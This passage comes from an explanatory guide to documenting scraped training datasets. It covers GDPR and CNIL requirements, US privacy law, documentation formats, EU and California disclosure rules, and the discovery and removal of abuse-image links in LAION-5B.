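Each controller needs its own legal basis, meaning one of the six grounds on which the GDPR allows processing, so a valid basis for CommonPool's curators would not carry over to the developer. The law firm Slaughter and May reads the draft guidelines as effectively ruling out consent, because scrapers have no relationship with the people in the data. Most developers rely on legitimate interests instead.

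The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out the three-step test for relying on legitimate interest. The first step requires the developer to have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a chatbot to assist users. A possible future use would not be enough.

The processing must also be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would reach the same goal. The curators trained models with and without blurred faces, and the two performed similarly on their tests, so anyone who turns off the blurring would have to explain what unblurred faces add. That would be hard, as would explaining why a general image model needs people's résumés.

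Finally, the developer weighs its interest against the rights of the people in the data, taking into account what they could reasonably expect. Maria might expect the photographer's future clients to see her portrait, but if it went online in 2016, she could hardly have expected a company to train an image generator on it.

Safeguards can tip this balance. The EDPB's examples include replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, leaving out particularly intrusive websites, following robots.txt, and waiting between collection and training so that people can object. A user should check which of these the dataset already has. FineWeb's curators replaced email addresses but not names. According to Hong and colleagues, CommonPool's download tool obeys a "no robots" tag on an individual image but ignores the site's robots.txt. A user who wants to rely on that safeguard therefore has to add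 the check.

Data about health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects get stronger protection. A controller can't rely on legitimate interests alone to process them and also needs an exception, such as explicit consent or proof that the person manifestly made the information public. A résumé that mentions a disability might fall under the second exception if the person it describes posted it openly. But 107 of the 168 matched résumés came from servers belonging to Bing and Pinterest, where a user can't tell who uploaded them.

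Hong and colleagues also treat faces as sensitive biometric data, which is too broad for ordinary photographs. Under the GDPR's recitals, a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that identify a person. Training a face-recognition system on Maria's portrait would probably meet that description, but training an image captioner would not.

According to the law firm Reed Smith, scraping that picks up sensitive data by accident isn't automatically unlawful under the draft guidelines, but the controller has to show concrete safeguards before, during and after training. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the controls the EDPB expects include deleting such data immediately after collection. A developer who receives CommonPool years later can still delete the sensitive data before training.

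On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position on amending the GDPR. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a new article would expressly allow developers to rely on legitimate interests when they build and run AI systems. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, so the law has not changed yet. In *AI*, the campaign group noyb called the plan "digital expropriation". According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states also want to keep the current definition of personal data, so Maria's portrait would still be covered.

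### Telling people who have never heard of the dataset

Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a controller that gets personal data from a source other than the person concerned must tell that person who the controller is, what it is doing with the data, where the data came from and what rights they have. It must normally do this within one month.

The controller does not have to tell people if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must then protect their interests in other ways, including by making the information public. The EDPB says that developers who scrape the web may use this exception only when they fully meet its conditions.

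The case for the exception is strong for Maria, because the developer knows her first name and a harbour but has no address for her. It is weaker for the résumés, since most list a phone number or email address. A developer who has kept 100,000 of them can't easily claim that nobody could be reached. Deleting the résumés is easier than writing to everyone, and it removes the need to justify using them.

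LAION published an online notice with broad details of its processing and an email address for takedown requests. A developer's notice needs to be specific to help anyone. Maria could not act on "We train on publicly available data." She would learn more from "In November 2026 we downloaded images listed in CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion web images. To object, send us the image or its address."

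When processing is based on legitimate interests, a person can object to it for reasons related to their own situation, and the controller must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. To honour an objection, the developer has to find the image. If Maria sends the address of her portrait, the developer can search the table for it. If she sends only the picture and its hash isn't in the table, the developer needs software that compares how images look. The developer can search by address or hash only if it kept those columns with the images.

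Deleting a row from a dataset doesn't remove what a model has already learned from that row. According to National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the EDPB's draft guidelines acknowledge both this and that a controller may not know everything it has collected.

### The French regulator's checks before reuse

According to *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024) by CNIL, France's data protection authority, whoever puts a dataset online is primarily responsible for checking that its publication is lawful. A re-user doesn't have to investigate everything but must not use a dataset that is manifestly unlawful, such as one made from a data leak. Using such a dataset may also be the French crime of concealment, which covers handling the proceeds of an offence.

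CNIL recommends four checks, which CNIL (2026) repeats as questions in a checklist. The table applies them to CommonPool.

| CNIL's check | Result for CommonPool |
|---|---|
| Does the description name the source? | Yes. The addresses come from Common Crawl's archives for 2014 to 2022. |
| Does the dataset plainly result from a crime, or has an authority ordered its deletion or banned its use? | Hong and colleagues report no such order. They couldn't tell whether some of the identity documents came from data breaches. |
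| Is the collection documented well enough to leave no clear doubt that it was lawful? | Partly. The datasheet describes the method, but the legal basis is unclear. |
| Does it contain sensitive data or data about criminal offences? | Yes, both. CNIL recommends further checks in this case. |

CommonPool does reasonably well on all but the last question. For the further checks, the developer would have to establish, for each piece of sensitive data, that the person it describes gave explicit consent or clearly made it public. Nobody can do this for billions of images, so in practice the developer has to filter the data or choose another dataset.

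The English version of CNIL's guidance forbids reusing a dataset that the re-user "cannot ignore" is unlawful, meaning that they can't plausibly claim not to know. Published audits therefore limit what re-users can claim not to know. A developer who downloads CommonPool today can't credibly claim to be unaware that it contains passports, although the passports don't by themselves make the whole dataset manifestly unlawful.

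CNIL, the French data protection authority, accepts that someone may re-use a dataset with minor illegalities if their own use complies with the GDPR. The re-user still needs a legal basis and must inform the people whose data they use, even if European law did not apply to whoever made the dataset.

CNIL expects more of someone who buys data, because a buyer can ask the seller questions. It recommends a contract that states the source, the context of collection, the legal basis and what the seller told the people whose data it collected. A buyer who relies on consent that the seller obtained must be able to prove that consent, and a clause promising that it is valid isn't enough. A developer who downloads a free dataset has no such contract and often has nobody to ask.

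### When someone trained a model unlawfully

The EDPB's 2024 opinion also covers models trained on personal data without a legal basis. If a developer trained such a model on CommonPool, the consequences would depend on who uses the model and whether it still contains personal data.

| Situation | The EDPB's position |
|---|---|
| The developer uses the model, which still contains personal data | Regulators decide case by case. The unlawful training counts against the developer if it claims legitimate interests for the later use. |
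| Another company uses the model, which still contains personal data | Regulators should consider whether that company made an appropriate check, for example for a data breach or a ruling against the developer. |
| The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it | If using the model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to that use, and the earlier breach shouldn't affect it. |

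The last row is hard to qualify for because the chance of extracting personal data from the model, or of getting it through ordinary queries, must be insignificant for everyone in the training data. Researchers have already reconstructed near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION data.

A regulator can fine the developer, restrict the processing, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that part can't be erased separately, the regulator can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. A developer who can find and remove individual sources has a better chance of avoiding the harsher orders. When someone claims that a model is anonymous, the EDPB wants regulators to look for documentation of each training source, including web addresses and the protective measures that the dataset's provider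 had already taken.

A developer who trains lawfully on a dataset that somebody else scraped unlawfully is most like the company that uses another's model, though none of the three situations matches exactly. For datasets, CNIL similarly advises checking the source, looking for rulings and breaches, and checking more carefully when the risk to people is greater.

### "Publicly available" in US law

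The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. Brown, Gruen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Web Scraping for Research* that courts have found the US anti-hacking law doesn't apply to websites open to the general public, so it does little to protect people whose information appears there. That law concerns access, but some states also regulate what companies do with personal information once they have it.

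California's privacy law covers for-profit businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as annual revenue above about $25 million. Oregon's law has no revenue threshold and covers many non-profits, but generally applies only to organisations that handle the data of at least 100,000 Oregon residents. Both laws exclude "publicly available" information from the personal data they protect, so whether they apply to scraped data depends largely on what that phrase means.

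Hong and colleagues argue that the exemption for publicly available information doesn't cover CommonPool. Both laws require a company to have a reasonable basis to believe that the person lawfully made the information public, and an automated scraper can't distinguish a résumé that its owner posted from one that someone else leaked. In California, information a person shared with a restricted audience doesn't qualify, and neither does biometric information that a business collected without the person's knowledge.

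This is a good argument against exempting the whole dataset, but it is weaker for individual images. Both laws also exempt information from widely distributed media, and the researchers concede that some of CommonPool, such as pictures from news sites, probably qualifies. Courts would have to decide how far "widely distributed media" extends to ordinary websites, and the researchers cite no ruling on a training dataset.

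Their argument about children in Oregon has a gap. Oregon requires opt-in consent for sensitive data, which includes a known child's personal data, and they conclude that nobody can avoid this requirement by scraping a public page. But they also say that Oregon doesn't count publicly available information as personal data, so the consent rule might not apply to a child's details that meet the definition of publicly available.

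In California and Oregon, "publicly available" is a legal conclusion about each person's information, so a user who writes it in a dataset's documentation is claiming more than that a crawler could open the page.

### The companies that downloaded IBM's face dataset

Illinois has a stricter law for biometric data. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to inform people and get their written consent before it obtains a scan of their face geometry, and lets them sue for $1,000 or more per violation.

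In 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset meant to make face recognition less biased. It contained measurements of faces in about a million photographs that people had posted on Flickr. Two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, found that the dataset included their photographs. In 2020 they sued IBM and, separately, several companies that had downloaded the dataset, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

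Microsoft argued early on that it had not collected anything from the two men. Judge James Robart let the main claim go ahead in 2021 because the law covers companies that "otherwise obtain" biometric data, which can include getting it from a third party.

The following year, he ruled for Microsoft and Amazon for a different reason. The Illinois law doesn't apply outside the state, and the companies had downloaded the data elsewhere, with too little connection to Illinois. A company whose staff downloaded such a dataset in Chicago could not count on the same defence, even if it had no contact with the people in the photographs.

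### Regulating the curator or each user

Hong and colleagues argue for addressing privacy at the "root", the dataset, before the "leaves", the many models trained on it. If a curator removes a passport from the dataset, later downloads won't include it. Otherwise the passport's owner would have to write to every developer who used CommonPool, and nobody has a list of them. Curators are also best placed to test a filter, because they can do it once before release, whereas thousands of users would each have to repeat the work.

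The main difficulty is that curators disclaim responsibility for what users do. CommonPool's curators intended it for academic research and don't condone training deployed models on it, but the licence on their table permits commercial use. LAION's researchers advised against using LAION-5B in deployed systems without careful investigation, but companies trained Stable Diffusion and Midjourney on parts of it.

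Some curators also place responsibility on the websites that host the data. When a person found their private medical photographs in LAION-5B and asked for their removal, a LAION author replied that the hosting website was responsible, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images". That was true, but other websites might have had copies, and LAION could have deleted the rows from its own table of links. LAION withdrew the entire dataset in December 2023, after a researcher found that it linked to images of child sexual abuse.

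The law can also be harder to apply to a dataset's original curators than to those who use it later. California's law doesn't cover academic curators who aren't running a business, though it may cover a large company that uses their dataset. The GDPR can apply to LAION, a German association, but it is less clear whether it applies to CommonPool's curators, who are mostly American. A rule for curators would also come too late to affect copies that people have already downloaded, or datasets already built from the original, such as DataComp-1B.

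Hong and colleagues only partly follow the root argument, since they also want state attorneys general to take action against prominent users of DataComp as a deterrent. CNIL's division of responsibility covers both publishers and users. The publisher answers for publishing the dataset, and the user makes basic checks and answers for their own use. This works badly if the publisher is beyond a regulator's reach, because then there may be no one to make the more thorough check.

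A CommonPool user can remove some of the personal data without looking at any images. In the smallest version, the keyword search for résumés flagged 3,770 of 12.8 million images, so removing them all would discard about 0.03% of the data. Most of the work is in running software to read the text in every image, and the search would still miss résumés that don't use the expected words.

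## Writing the record

By this stage a team has notes of uneven quality. Some describe tests the team ran last week, and others repeat a sentence from a curator's paper. The written record has to distinguish the two, because most readers will never see the notes.

### Answering a question about someone else's work

Datasheet questions about collection rarely specify who acted. For example, one question is whether the people in the data were notified. The photographer, the site host, CommonPool's curators and the developer could each have notified Maria about her portrait, so a good answer addresses each separately: "We notified nobody. CommonPool's curators state in their datasheet, which we read on 16 November 2026, that they notified nobody. We do not know whether photographers or websites notified the people shown."

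Each part of that answer gives the person who acted, what the team knows, and how the team knows it. The first sentence records first-hand knowledge, the second records a relayed claim, and the third records something the team doesn't know. A relayed claim needs the date it was made and the date the team read it, if the writer can find them, because curators sometimes edit their pages.

"Not applicable" is right only when nobody could have acted differently, as with the computer-generated mathematics problems in The Pile. Somebody could have asked Maria for her consent, so a developer who didn't help collect the data should answer "unknown".

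Answering just "no" causes similar trouble, because readers will take it to cover everyone who handled the data. "There was no ethical review" is a claim about Common Crawl, the curators and their universities, so it is safer to write "We conducted no ethical review", which covers only the people writing the record.

"Unknown" is more useful if the writer adds where they looked: "Unknown. On 16 November 2026 we searched the paper, the datasheet and the Hugging Face page, and wrote to the contact address. We had no reply by 1 December."

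The record needs more than the curators' list of problems. Ciston (2025), in a field guide for people who work with existing datasets, advises looking for consent problems the creators don't mention, since circumstances may have changed or the new use may raise new ones. CommonPool's datasheet covers academic research, so it is of little use to a company that wants to put faces into a commercial product.

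A public record can also reveal too much. A team that finds passports in its download should publish how many it found and how it searched, but not the image addresses, which would lead readers to the passports. The team should keep the addresses in a private file and use them to delete the images.

### What the standard formats ask

The datasheet has more questions about collection than other documentation formats, but Gebru and colleagues wrote them for the people who collected the data. Other formats suit a downstream user better in some respects.

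Hugging Face's template for dataset cards has headings for how the source data was collected and who produced it. If an uploader doesn't fill in a section, the words "More Information Needed" remain under its heading. Keeping them there is more honest than deleting the heading, though it looks careless.

Croissant, the machine-readable format, comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires every file to include a licence, a creator and a publication date, but only recommends describing where the data came from. One example in the specification credits a file to the Common Crawl Foundation and gives the date the crawl ended.

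Authors can attach an origin to a whole dataset, a file or a single column, which suits CommonPool. A user could credit the alt-text to Common Crawl's archive, the matching scores to the curators and the images to the user's own download. The user could also attach separate conditions of use to the image column, so that software reading "CC-BY-4.0" would not apply that licence to the photographs.

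The "complete data lineage" that MLCommons (2026) advertises is complete only if everyone along the chain has filled in their part. A valid file also doesn't show whether anyone tested an entry, so a date passed along unchecked looks the same as a checked one unless the author adds a note.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects papers submitted without its checklist. One item covers existing assets, meaning datasets, code and models made by someone else. Authors should cite the original paper, give the version and name the licence. If they repackage a dataset, they should give both the original licence and the new one. If they can't find this information, NeurIPS encourages them to ask the creators.

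On the NeurIPS checklist, "NA" can mean either that a question is not applicable or that the information is not available. A reviewer who reads "NA" beside the licence question can't tell whether the paper used no outside data or used a dataset with no licence. Authors can avoid this ambiguity by answering "no" and giving a reason. NeurIPS accepts that answer and offers a sample reason: "we were unable to find the license for the dataset we used".

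The conference asks more of people who submit a dataset, including a processed version of an existing one. NeurIPS (2026) requires a Croissant file and warns that the hosting platforms generate only its basic fields. Authors must add the rest "where relevant", including the collection method, the time frame and any sensitive personal information. That wording leaves room for the same mistake as "not applicable", and the list has no field for consent. The conference's code of ethics partly fills that gap by telling anyone who creates a dataset with real people's data to ask for consent or explain why they couldn't.

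NIST, the US standards body, has gone furthest in treating collection as a series of handoffs. Its *Extended Outline* (2025) proposed a dataset template with fields for the source, the date and method of acquisition, consent, and the chain of custody. It also distinguished the people who made the dataset from those who documented it, a distinction that a downstream user needs to make in the first line of the record.

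NIST published a fuller draft in July 2026, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), with several changes that help users of scraped data. Writers can give the collection period as "unknown" and can split it into stages. Writers who can't list every source should still describe the kinds of sources and how a source of each kind would have entered the dataset, for instance through a web crawl. The 2025 outline told writers to identify "all parties" with rights in the data, which no CommonPool user could do. The new draft only recommends including information about rightsholders.

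The draft is weaker on consent. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend describing consent procedures if the collection method "would require informed consent", and otherwise make the field optional. A team that decides scraping doesn't require consent could leave the field out, and its document would still conform. The draft is a proposal for a voluntary standard, and NIST took comments on it until 16 September.

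| Format | What it covers when the data came from others | What happens when the answer is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Method, dates, collectors, notice, consent and ethical review, on the assumption that the writer took part | The writer chooses the words |
| Hugging Face dataset card | How the source data was collected and who produced it, in free text | "More Information Needed" stays on the page |
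| Croissant 1.1 | Creator and licence (required), origin of the data (recommended) | A file without an origin is still valid |
| NeurIPS checklist | Citation, version and licence, plus the terms of any scraped website | "No" with a reason is acceptable, and "NA" is ambiguous |
| NIST's 2026 draft | Sources, methods, dates, consent, chain of custody and rightsholders | Dates can be "unknown", and many other fields are optional |

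None of the five formats requires the writer to separate claims they checked from claims they relayed. The simplest solution is to write one graded table and copy from it into whichever format a conference, customer or platform requires.

Many uploaders write no documentation. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, counted 2,305,649 models on Hugging Face in December 2025, and 753,881 of them (33%) had no documentation file. In a sample of 16 documented models, they saw no relation between how elaborate the documentation was and how often people downloaded the model. The sample is very small and covers models rather than datasets, but if the pattern holds more widely, uploaders have little to gain from documenting their work unless somebody requires it.

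### The EU's public summary of training data

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is free and open source. They must use the form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

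How much a provider must reveal depends on who collected the data. A provider that crawled the web itself, or had someone do it on its behalf, must name the crawler, give the dates and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The European Commission's form doesn't require a list of domains for data that an independent collector scraped. The Commission excludes "publicly available datasets already compiled by third parties" from that part of the form and gives Common Crawl as an example. The table shows what the form requires for each way of obtaining data.

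| How the web data reached the provider | Does the provider name the dataset? | Does it list domains? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider ran its own crawler | It names the crawler | Yes |
| A contractor crawled on the provider's behalf | It names the crawler | Yes |
| The provider downloaded a Common Crawl archive or FineWeb | Yes, if the dataset is "large" | No |
| The provider bought data that a broker had already scraped for sale | Only if the dataset is publicly known | No |

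A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind, such as text, that the provider used. At most 33 datasets can be large by this definition. If a company trained on as much public text as Marin's 25.25 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 760 billion tokens. The whole GPT-NL corpus has 523 billion tokens, so the company could cover it with a general description.

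The domain list leaves out independently collected data, but how much this matters depends on whether outsiders can open the dataset. If a summary names FineWeb and gives the version, a newspaper can search the dataset's page addresses for its own site and learn more than it would from a list of top domains. The provider may have used only part of the dataset, so the search shows which pages could have been in the training data.

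Outsiders can't search a broker's private dataset. The Commission says it asks for little detail about licensed data because the rightsholders are parties to the licence and already know the details. That reasoning can't justify the rule for brokers' data, because this category consists of datasets that the rightsholders have not licensed. A provider can also keep a dataset's name out of the summary by keeping it out of the press. The publishers with the most reason to ask whether a model used their articles therefore get the least information.

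A provider can leave the domains of brokered data off its domain list only if the broker wasn't working on its behalf. A broker that crawls a list of sites the provider chose is clearly a contractor, while one that sells the same archive to everybody is not. The case is less clear when a broker adds sites to its regular crawl at the provider's request, and a cautious provider would list those domains.

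CommonPool also fits under two headings. The curators compiled the table of addresses and published it for free, so it could go in the section for public datasets. But the provider scrapes the images from other people's servers, so it could also go in the section with the domain list. The Commission tells providers to report a dataset only once, under the most relevant heading. A provider could reasonably name CommonPool as a public dataset and attach the list of domains as an optional comment. The list would be easy to make, although many of the entries would be hosting services rather than the photographers' own sites.

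On the form, providers must also describe how they respected opt-outs, including the methods honoured, "as applicable, by third parties from which datasets have been obtained". The duty to find out whether a third party's crawler had obeyed robots.txt was dropped during the drafting of the voluntary code of practice, but a provider that uses FineWeb still has third-party methods to describe here.

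A better answer than "Our data sources respect opt-outs" is: "Common Crawl states that its crawler obeys the robots.txt rules it finds at each visit. We compared 300 pages with the archived rules in November 2026 and found no violations. We did not remove sites that opted out later." The form doesn't require this check, but the provider must complete the form accurately and in good faith.

### California's disclosure law and Article 10

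California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. It covers systems released since 2022. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether any of the data is copyrighted, whether the developer bought or licensed it, whether it contains personal information, and when it was collected.

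Unlike the EU's form, the law treats scraped data the same whoever did the scraping, so a developer can't shorten its answer by buying from a broker. But the law doesn't require developers to list domains, so they might be able to describe billions of works as "web pages and images from public sources". The question about dates is ambiguous for reused data. For CommonPool, an honest answer would give the dates of the crawls, the curators' download and the developer's own download.

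Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law shortly before it took effect, arguing among other things that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, so it stayed in force, but the ruling did not settle xAI's claims.

Article 10 of the AI Act will set more demanding requirements, but for fewer providers. It covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers must manage their training data with attention to how it was collected, where it came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. Their technical documentation must also describe the datasets' provenance, and the Act mentions datasheets as a way to do this. This documentation is for regulators, and providers don't have to publish it.

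The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for others, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The question about original purpose will be especially hard to answer for scraped data. A user can report that CommonPool's curators collected images for a research competition. But the photographer put Maria's portrait online to attract clients, Maria may have wanted only a nice picture, and someone who uploaded a CV wanted a job. A provider can describe such purposes in general terms but can't establish them for millions of images, so a developer of a high-risk system would do better to choose data with a known purpose while there is still time.

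### A worked record

Suppose a small team wants to train a captioning model. It takes CommonPool's smallest version, which lists 12.8 million images, and keeps the 6.3 million rows with English captions. It manages to download 4.7 million of those images, discards 400,000 whose hashes don't match the curators' table, and trains on the remaining 4.3 million. The counts are invented, but the download rate is close to what Lee and colleagues found.

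The table compares the answers such a team might write in a hurry with better ones.

| Question | Weak answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the dataset? | "CommonPool, 12.8 million images, CC-BY-4.0." | "4.3 million images listed in CommonPool's smallest version (first-hand; commit hash in our log). CC-BY-4.0 covers the curators' table. We did not trace the images' own licences." |
| Who collected it? | "Common Crawl." | "Common Crawl saved the pages that linked to the images, and the curators extracted the links (relayed from their 2023 paper). We downloaded the images (first-hand)." |
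| When? | "2014 to 2022." | "The pages date from 2014 to 2022, and the curators first downloaded the images between December 2022 and March 2023 (both relayed). We downloaded ours on 9 to 14 November 2026 (first-hand)." |
| Is anything missing? | "Some links were broken." | "We requested 6.3 million images and received 4.7 million. We discarded 400,000 that did not match their hashes (checked, 14 November 2026)." |
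| Did anyone notify the people shown? | "Not applicable. The images are public." | "We notified nobody individually (first-hand). The curators state that they notified nobody (relayed). Whether photographers or websites did is unknown." |
| Did they consent? | "Yes. Common Crawl respects robots.txt." | "Unknown, both for the people shown and for the photographers. A robots.txt file gives only the site operator's wishes." |
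| Did anyone refuse? | "We found no opt-outs." | "Lee and colleagues found copyright claims on 2.6% of the English images in this version in 2025 (relayed). At that rate, about 110,000 of ours have one. Our download tool did not read robots.txt (first-hand)." |
| Was there ethical review? | "Exempt." | "We held none (first-hand). The curators state that nobody formally reviewed CommonPool (relayed)." |
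| Does it contain personal data? | "No. Faces are blurred." | "Yes. Hong and colleagues found passports and CVs in this version in 2025 (relayed). We kept face blurring on (first-hand), though their audit found that it misses some faces. We searched the text in the images for CV keywords and removed 1,270 (checked, 20 November 2026)." |
| Was the collection lawful? | "Yes. All data comes from public sources." | "We have not established this for the earlier downloads. Our lawyer assessed our own download and use on 2 November 2026 (first-hand)." |

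Two of the weak answers, on who collected the images and on personal data, are plainly false. "We found no opt-outs" is worse in a way, because a team that never looked for opt-outs could truthfully write it.

Some of the better answers are unflattering. The team admits that its tool ignored robots.txt, and a photographer could use that admission in a complaint. But the team would have to give the same answer if a regulator asked, and writing it down may prompt somebody to go back and check robots.txt before training starts. That would take little work here because the team still has the image addresses.

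A shorter version can go on the model's page: "We trained on 4.3 million images listed in CommonPool, a 2023 table of web image addresses, and downloaded them ourselves in November 2026. We have not traced the images' licences, and we do not know whether the photographers or the people shown agreed to this use. Researchers have found identity documents in CommonPool. You can write to us to have an image removed."

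### When the information does not exist

The main objection to requiring such records is that much of the information doesn't exist. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, raised this objection in 2025 against AB 412, a California bill that would make developers document copyrighted works in their training data and answer owners who ask about them. The EFF argued that developers often can't find out who owns a work they took from the web or whether the owner has registered it. It said large companies could pay lawyers to try, or buy licences, while small developers and researchers would give up.

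The objection is right about ownership. Many web pages don't name the owner of every text and picture on them, and a page's address can suggest the wrong owner, as with the welfare article on macdougal.com. A four-person team could not identify the owners of 4.3 million photographs, however diligent it was.

But this is an argument against requiring teams to find out what they don't know. Reporting what they know, what they have only read and what they couldn't discover takes much less work. The record in the table takes a few days at most, and nearly all of it comes from the team's own log and a handful of published papers.

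An honest "unknown" also helps readers make decisions. A customer who sees that nobody knows whether the people in the pictures consented can decide against using the model for advertising. Someone choosing between two datasets can see that one has a traceable licence for every item and the other has none, which "not applicable" would have hidden.

The EU's form already allows some missing information. Providers of models from before August 2025 can leave gaps if the information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, but they must state and justify each one. If a provider has no link to a large public dataset, it can give the collection dates as "not known".

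If readers accept "unknown" everywhere, a team can use it as an excuse not to look. It helps to reserve the word for things the team tried and failed to find out, or that nobody outside could find out, and to write "we did not check" for the rest. For example, it is unknown whether Maria agreed to have her portrait online, but the team could have checked whether the server with her portrait refused AI crawlers in November 2026.

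Rules that depend on what the writer knows favour teams that never searched the data. For example, Amironesei and Dunietz would require a description of personal data only if the dataset is "known" to contain some. They partly make up for this by requiring a risk analysis when someone has publicly traced harm to the dataset or a similar one.

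## Acting when an upstream dataset is corrected or withdrawn

A record describes a dataset as it was when the record was written. It becomes wrong when curators later fix bugs, remove websites after legal notices or take the whole dataset offline. These changes also don't erase existing copies of the old data. Taking Books3 offline did not affect the copies developers already had, and Common Crawl leaves pages in its published archives after their owners ask for removal.

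Smaller corrections get lost in the same way. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports this for EU laws, internet standards and retracted scientific papers. Its author co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool, so the result needs independent replication.

### The links in LAION-5B

The best-documented case is LAION-5B, the table of image links at issue in Kneschke's lawsuit. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) calls the dataset "*not* a finished data product" and strongly recommends it for academic research only, but also reports that the developers of Stable Diffusion had already trained on three of its subsets.

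LAION-5B's curators had tried to filter out illegal images, partly with keywords such as "underaged", which people who post abuse images are unlikely to use. An early warning came in August 2022, when someone reported a suspicious caption to Hugging Face, where people could download the dataset. One of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

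David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began a systematic search of LAION's links for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in September 2023. He described the method in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. His team never downloaded the images, because the law doesn't let people go looking for CSAM. They started with the links that LAION's software had scored as most likely to be explicit and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that may view such material, checked the matches.

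LAION-5B's curators had represented each image as a list of numbers, so that similar images had similar numbers. Thiel's team searched for images whose numbers were close to those of the confirmed images, which gave them hundreds of thousands of new candidates to scan. They also compared the hashes in the dataset's metadata with a US database of known abuse images. Unlike PhotoDNA, this comparison cannot detect a slightly altered copy.

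Thiel (2023) published the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* on 20 December. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, the team had found 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them. The validated images amount to about one link in 5.8 million, far too few for a small random sample to catch.

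About 30% of the addresses the team checked no longer worked, so people who had downloaded the images earlier probably received more illegal ones than Thiel counted.

### What holders of an old copy could do

LAION took LAION-5B offline on 19 December 2023. After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) wrote that the GDPR required immediate deletion of the abuse material. It also urged everyone who used the dataset to delete it or remove the suspected links.

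Users who had only the table held links to the images, but Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full set "absolutely" had abuse material on their drives, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to stop it.

Removing only the bad links was close to impossible because nobody could publish a list of them. Thiel explained to Hendrix that repositories of this kind log every change, so if LAION had deleted a few thousand rows, the public log would have contained the addresses of a few thousand abuse images. O'Brien and Hadero (2023) reported in *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children* that he therefore advised anyone who had built training sets from LAION-5B to "delete them or work with intermediaries to clean the material". For a small team without a child protection partner, the safe choice was to delete everything.

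LAION had no good way to reach most of these people. It put a notice on its website, but many users had no reason to look there, and some had got the links through another dataset without knowing that LAION-5B was its source. LAION itself learned of the report from Bloomberg only a day before publication. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that it is also hard to clean an open dataset, or to stop its distribution, when no central authority hosts the data.

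### How Re-LAION-5B solved the problem of the list

LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. The Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a similar charity, had supplied about 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and their addresses. LAION could match these against its own data because in early 2023 it had computed a hash for every image to guard against people swapping the pictures behind its links. It removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008, without opening any of them. Many of the other links were probably dead.

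LAION also deleted millions of other links. For the main version, it removed about 65 million rows that its software scored as very likely explicit and whose text contained suspicious keywords, and for a stricter version, "research-safe", it removed about 176 million. This makes the change safe to publish, because only about one in 29,000 of the rows removed from the main version contained an illegal link. Users can compare the old and new tables and delete every row missing from the new one without learning which links were illegal.

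The comparison may remove more pairs than the difference between LAION's totals. LAION-5B had 5.85 billion pairs and LAION gives 5.53 billion for Re-LAION-5B, a difference of about 320 million.

LAION argued that its count refuted claims of many thousands of illegal links. Thiel had told Hendrix his "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what his team found. LAION's check is much stronger evidence about images that child protection groups already knew about, but a list of known images can't show how many unknown ones remain.

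People who want the new version must first state their affiliation, which should make it easier for LAION to warn them next time. LAION again strongly advised against industrial use, although the Apache-2.0 licence it chose permits it.

Some researchers have moved to the cleaned data. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), for example, describes a captioned subset of Re-LAION-5B. Image companies' response is harder to determine. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that developers still widely use LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of images that software selected as attractive, but have become cautious about disclosing their training data. Unless a developer gives the version, an outsider can't tell whether a model's training images came from the old table or the new one.

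### Datasets that people kept using

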